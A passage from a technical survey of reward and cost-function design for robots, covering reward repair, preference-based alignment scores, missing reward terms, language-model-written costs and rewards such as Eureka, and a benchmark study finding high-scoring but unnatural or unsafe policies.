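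The benchmarks were the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks from Pan and colleagues' study, plus a small grid on which a robot waters tomatoes. Each method was run nine times. On every task except traffic, the repaired reward did significantly better than all the alternatives in at least one round of comparisons. Once the comparisons had begun, no alternative did significantly better than the repaired reward on any task.

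The tomato task also shows how a reward learned from comparisons alone can go wrong. One such method was trained on 1,800 comparisons in which runs that visited more tomatoes were always better. It learned to reward being next to a tomato, so the robot stayed at a single plant.

In the tomato task, repair worked with slightly noisier answers but got worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise. At that level, an evaluator who had judged a pair correctly 90% of the time did so only 75% of the time. Repair also failed in this task when the starting reward was a random network. In the glucose task, the repaired reward was still exploitable, because training a policy on it for much longer than during the repair eventually made the results worse.

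The method also needs many comparisons. Each round used 361 for the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic, all from a simulated evaluator. At ten seconds each, the pandemic comparisons would take a person more than 17 hours per round. But they involve only 158 different runs, so a person could rate each run once and software could derive the comparisons from the ratings. Muslimani and colleagues used this approach to obtain thousands of pairs per person from existing ratings.

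### From scoring weights to learning them

The Moon-landing study measures alignment with the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. Using it requires an expert who can say which of two runs is better and a practitioner who adjusts the weights until the reward ranks the runs the same way. The score falls if the reward ties two runs that the expert ranked. With 12 pairs correct, none wrong and 3 tied, the score is 12/√(15 × 12), or 0.89.

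Tuning by hand remained laborious even with the score, so Muslimani and colleagues also had a program maximise it. The score jumps whenever a pair changes order, which makes it hard to optimise by following its slope. They therefore replaced it with a smooth version, the average over all pairs of

y · tanh(α(R₁ − R₂)),

where y is 1 if the person prefers run 1 and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the function rises. The usual loss in preference learning keeps growing as a pair becomes more wrongly ranked. If a reward rates the worse run 3 points too high, the usual loss is about 3, and at 30 points it is 30. With α = 1, the smooth score barely changes between the two, so a few mislabelled pairs cannot dominate the fit.

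Using one person's 148 comparisons, the program found weights that led to successful landings in 70% of runs, compared with 50% with the usual loss. The difference was not statistically significant, and the default reward achieved 100%. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the program learned a whole reward network from an average of 5,700 pairs per person. The resulting policies scored 1,011 on the true reward, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on it directly.

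The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the program learned only the weight on progress along the track, from 1,429 pairs. It set the weight to 7.0, and the average lap took 270.7 seconds. The usual loss gave a weight of 0.5 and an average lap of 277.7 seconds, while the default reward, with a weight of 1.0, gave 276.0 seconds. But the researchers labelled these pairs by lap time, so this result tests the fitting method and not people's judgment.

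A perfect score doesn't determine the weights either. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large α and without labelling errors, every reward that ranks all the pairs correctly is equally good under the smooth score. Two such rewards can still lead to different policies, which may behave in ways that none of the clips showed.

### When a term is missing

If the list of terms is incomplete, inference can assign the missing requirement to a term that resembles it. Suppose a person pushes a cart gently because it carries something fragile. She gives distance and effort a weight of 1 each, and protecting the load adds a further 3 on the squared push. She therefore removes 0.390 of the remaining distance per step. An observer who lists only distance and effort concludes that effort has a weight of 4. This predicts her behaviour well while the cart is loaded. When the cart is empty,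 she would remove 0.618 of the remaining distance per step, but the inferred cost function still gives 0.390.

Inverse reward design can handle a term that never mattered in training, such as the one for lava, as long as the candidate costs include it. If the robot's sensors cannot distinguish lava from dirt, every candidate cost treats lava as safe, so the robot is not uncertain about it. The experiment with classified terrain came close to this, since the classifier had to label lava as dirt, grass or target.

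He and Dragan let the designer add a term at any time. The software then measures the new term in all the runs from her earlier designs and recomputes the posterior. But the software chooses environments that distinguish between its candidate objectives, so it can't deliberately choose one to reveal a term that all of them lack. The designer will notice the omission only if it happens to show in an environment chosen for another reason.

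Reward repair depends least on the list, because nobody has to name what is missing. In the pandemic task, the written reward omits the political cost of restrictions, and the learned correction compensated for that omission. This works only if the missing requirement depends on variables the network receives. If the state does not record whether the cart's load is fragile, the network can't learn to favor gentle motion only for fragile loads.

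A Trajectory Alignment Coefficient that stays below 1 can indicate a missing term. If two clips have the same total on every listed term and the expert prefers one of them, no weights can reproduce her choice, so the score cannot reach 1. Labelling mistakes can also keep it below 1. The smooth version of the coefficient makes a missing term easier to overlook because it largely ignores pairs that the reward ranks badly wrong. Muslimani and colleagues identify context that the terms do not capture as one source of such pairs, so a designer who uses the smooth version should watch those clips before dismissing them as noise.

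## Do language models write better cost functions?

Inferring a cost from people takes demonstrations, comparisons or repeated questions, but a large language model can propose one from a single sentence, such as "open the drawer". The model can pick terms from a fixed library, and an MPC planner then minimises their sum straight away. It can also write the reward as a program, and a learning algorithm then trains a policy on it.

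### Choosing terms for a planner

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the library design. It uses the weighted sum of residual norms described earlier and the MPC software of Howell and colleagues. GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes the motion in words, with details such as how high the torso should be or which object the hand should approach. It then turns the description into calls to library functions. For the drawer, the resulting cost has one term for the distance between the palm and the handle and another for how far the drawer is from fully open.

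Without the description step, the model often left out the first of these terms. A planner with a short horizon then has little to guide the hand to the handle, because the drawer doesn't move until the hand gets there.

The model sets the targets and can switch off a term by giving it a weight of zero, but Yu and colleagues chose the default weights to give the terms about the same magnitude. They report that the system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks for a four-legged robot and a robot hand, compared with 50% for a system in which the model called ready-made movement skills.

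A user can also correct the robot while watching it. In one session, the user asked the four-legged robot to moonwalk on its hind legs, then had to explain that this means walking backwards while the feet swing as if walking forwards.

The planner's movements were too dynamic for a real arm, so Yu and colleagues wrote another term by hand to penalise high hand and joint speeds and fast movement of the object. A user who asks a robot to push a box would probably not think to mention these requirements. The library also could not express a cost that changes during the task.

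### Staged costs, revised after failed runs

Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objectives as Policies*, give GPT-5.6 Sol an image of the scene as well as the instruction, and have it write a sequence of stages. Each stage has its own running terms, terminal terms, weights and completion thresholds. The controller moves to the next stage when every terminal residual is within its threshold. Erez and colleagues wrote similar exit conditions by hand for Atlas.

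The library has 12 terms, for quantities such as distances, angles, contacts and the opening of the gripper. If r is a residual, s its scale and τ its threshold, the two kinds of term are

running term: √(1 + (r/s)²) − 1

terminal term: (max(0, r − τ)/s)².

Dividing the residual by the scale s removes its unit. The running term is Tassa and colleagues' smooth absolute value divided by its constant α, which is set equal to s. The table shows both terms for a position error, with the scale and threshold both set to 10 millimetres.

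| Position error | Running term | Terminal term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.12 | 0 |
| 10 mm | 0.41 | 0 |
| 20 mm | 1.24 | 1 |
| 50 mm | 4.10 | 16 |

The planner looks 1.2 seconds ahead, averages the running terms over that time and adds the terminal terms for the last state of the plan. For carrying a blackboard eraser to a box, the model wrote running terms for holding the eraser 46.5 millimetres above the top of the box, aligning the two, closing the gripper and keeping hold of the eraser. The stage ends when the eraser is within 10 millimetres of its target and still in the gripper.

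Lu and colleagues also add hand-written penalties to every stage for joint speed, abrupt changes in the input, large contact forces, and movement of any object that the model did not list as one to move. The last penalty is a practical version of the earlier remedy of leaving omitted attributes unchanged, and it is feasible here because the simulator has a list of all the objects.

The model reviews its draft once before any run. The controller then tries the program in a simulated copy of the scene. If the run fails, the model receives six snapshots of measurements, including positions, contacts and residuals, along with the last measurements for each completion condition. It then revises the program. In one trial, the last stage still included the term for holding the eraser, so the robot did not place and release it. In the next revision, the model removed the term and added a stage for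 the eraser to settle, and the run succeeded.

Lu and colleagues ran ten trials of each of four tasks: placing the eraser on a box, tilting a cup, pushing a box directly and pushing it with the eraser. They judged success by fixed criteria, such as moving the box at least 60 millimetres, so the model could not succeed by loosening its own thresholds.

| Rounds of feedback allowed | Success without self-review | Success with self-review |
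|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 85% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 97.5% |

These figures are cumulative: a trial counts as a success if any of its programs so far has worked, so extra attempts would raise them even without feedback. With self-review, the first program worked in nine, four, seven and six of the ten trials on the four tasks. If each further attempt were a fresh program with the same chance of working, the average success rate would be 92% after three attempts and 99% after six, compared with the observed 90% and 97.5%. Lu and colleagues do not report a test with fresh programs, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributes, though the eraser example shows that it can lead the model to fix a specific error.

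The benefit of the library is clearer. When the model wrote cost terms without it, first-attempt success fell from 65% to 35% with self-review and from 50% to 20% without self-review.

The team took five programs per task that had worked in simulation and ran each on a real arm with the objects in two new arrangements. The programs succeeded in 32 of 40 runs, or 80%, but this rate doesn't cover instructions whose programs failed in simulation. Most failures on three of the four tasks came from poor grasps. The cup, for example, slipped from a grip that the simulator had predicted would hold, probably because the friction estimate was wrong. That would be an error in the physics model, and the cost function may have been fine.

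### Writing reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, did without a library. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the available variables. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and a standard algorithm trained a policy on each. A fixed task score, such as forward speed or whether a door is open, then determined which reward was best. GPT-4 received that reward's code with statistics from training and wrote 16 new versions. Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, which comes to 400 policies. If F is the task score, the search tries to

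choose the reward R that maximises F(the policy trained on R).

The statistics list the value of every term at regular points during training, which is information that a learner receiving only the sum does not have. The prompt suggests that the model consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping any term that barely changes, and that it rescale any term much larger than the others. When Ma and colleagues removed the per-term statistics and gave the model only the task score, average performance on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

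*Eureka*'s generated rewards beat the human-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Its search had an advantage because it chose its reward by the same score used in the final comparison, but the training settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, which favoured them.

A high score does not mean that each term does what its name suggests. In a published example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities:

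penalty = exp(−10 · (speed − 5)) if the speed is above 5, and 0 otherwise.

This penalty shrinks as the object spins faster. It is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1, 0.007 at 5.5 and practically zero at 10, so the reward penalises only speeds just above the threshold. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, though the increase may be due to chance, since the search trained only one policy per reward. Either way, the score alone gives no reason to reject the term.

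Ma and colleagues recognise that the task score, which was forward speed for a running humanoid, may not match what people want. In a separate experiment, a person described in words what was wrong with the humanoid's gait, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Twenty students then compared videos of the resulting policy and the policy trained with the best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the policy from human feedback, which ran slightly slower but more stably.

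### Six methods under the same conditions

Many variants of *Eureka* followed, but they were tested with different language models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs such methods in one framework, and compares six of them on up to 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 writes all the rewards. Each search trains 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds, except for CARD searches, which train only four.

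REvolve, which keeps several groups of promising rewards instead of only the best one, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. On HumanoidBench it came second to RDA, in which a vision-language model judges images of the robot's behaviour. None of the other methods consistently beat another.

The researchers also tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

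- using the policy from the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward, instead of the final policy;
- summarising the feedback to the language model;
- ranking rewards by success at the task;
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

This list does not include feedback on separate terms, although Ma and colleagues found that it had a large effect. The two studies used different tasks. Claude Opus 5 is also much more capable than the 2023 version of GPT-4, and a newer model may benefit less from this feedback. That is a guess, because *A Bird's-Eye View* did not systematically vary the model.

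Simple choices also worked well in combination. The researchers started from RDA, tried 24 configurations on four tasks and kept the best. That configuration and a variant that ranks rewards by the benchmark's own measure took the top two places overall, even when the ranking left out the tasks used for development.

Later rounds brought smaller gains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly retune their coefficients. The model therefore does much the same thing as the Bayesian optimisation described earlier, although it can also add or rewrite terms.

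The revisions did not bring the generated rewards closer to the hand-written ones. The study measured the distance between each round's best reward and the *reference reward* supplied with the benchmark, ignoring differences due only to scale or potential-based shaping. Across four methods and ten tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations and rose in ten. A reward's distance from the reference was also almost unrelated to how well its policy scored.

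It is also unclear how much revision helps beyond generating more candidates. With a budget of 16 rewards, *Eureka* did about as well on seven of ten tasks when it wrote all 16 at once as when it repeatedly revised one reward. Revision helped on the other three, which the first attempts had not solved. *Objectives as Policies* has a similar open question about feedback.

### High scores and strange behaviour

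The language model never receives the reference reward in these experiments, but four of the six methods use that reward to pick the winning candidate on three of the four sets of tasks. The search can then favour behaviour that the reference reward wrongly rates highly. To check whether high scores matched what people want, two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies for whether the robot completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked.

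Raters assessed 67 HumanoidBench policies for walking and crawling. Nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this was not an artifact of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place, and both earned a comparable reward.

The reference reward seems to score very different ways of moving about equally well, so a search that uses it does not favor a normal walk. In the earlier classification, this is an omitted requirement. These results do not show that the reward ranks hopping above walking, because the MPC controller of Meser and colleagues, which had extra terms for balance and posture, also earned the full walking reward.

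A more serious case comes from Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks. A policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but a single dangerous moment may barely affect a total over 1,000 steps. Assistax already had a separate reward representing the patient's preferences that could have exposed the problem, since the policy did poorly on it.

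The main weakness of the human study is that both raters were authors of the paper. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. They also agreed less about naturalness than about completion, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.83 on the clips that both rated. Across the whole study, the raters judged the task largely completed in 75 clips and found only 11 of those clearly unnatural. The two scripted policies and the force on the patient's arm are firmer evidence, because the rewards and the force come from the simulator rather than the raters.

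### What selection by a score can fix

Automation reduces the work of trial and error and catches mistakes that lower the task score. If a generated reward teaches a robot to fall on purpose, the robot will not reach its target, and the search will discard that reward. As with Bayesian optimisation, the designer only has to score the finished run. For the drawer, it may be enough to check whether it is open.

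But the search can select a policy that violates a requirement the score leaves out, and testing more candidates can make this more likely. Suppose 5% of generated rewards lead to a policy that gets the highest score through bad behaviour. If the candidates are independent, a search that trains 40 policies has an 87% chance of finding at least one such policy, and will then select one. Selecting by a benchmark score therefore moves much of the specification problem from the reward to the score.

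Replacing the score with a vision-language model that rates images of the robot does not clearly solve this. In the BIRD study, the model's ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. Some of the model's disagreement may be justified, since the benchmark score can be wrong. But a model that receives only images cannot reliably estimate how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm.

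In the two MPC systems, people wrote some of the safety terms and kept them outside the model's control. Designers of learned policies could partly remedy the problem in the same way, with constraints that apply to every candidate. For example, a limit on peak contact force would have ruled out the scratching policy regardless of its score.
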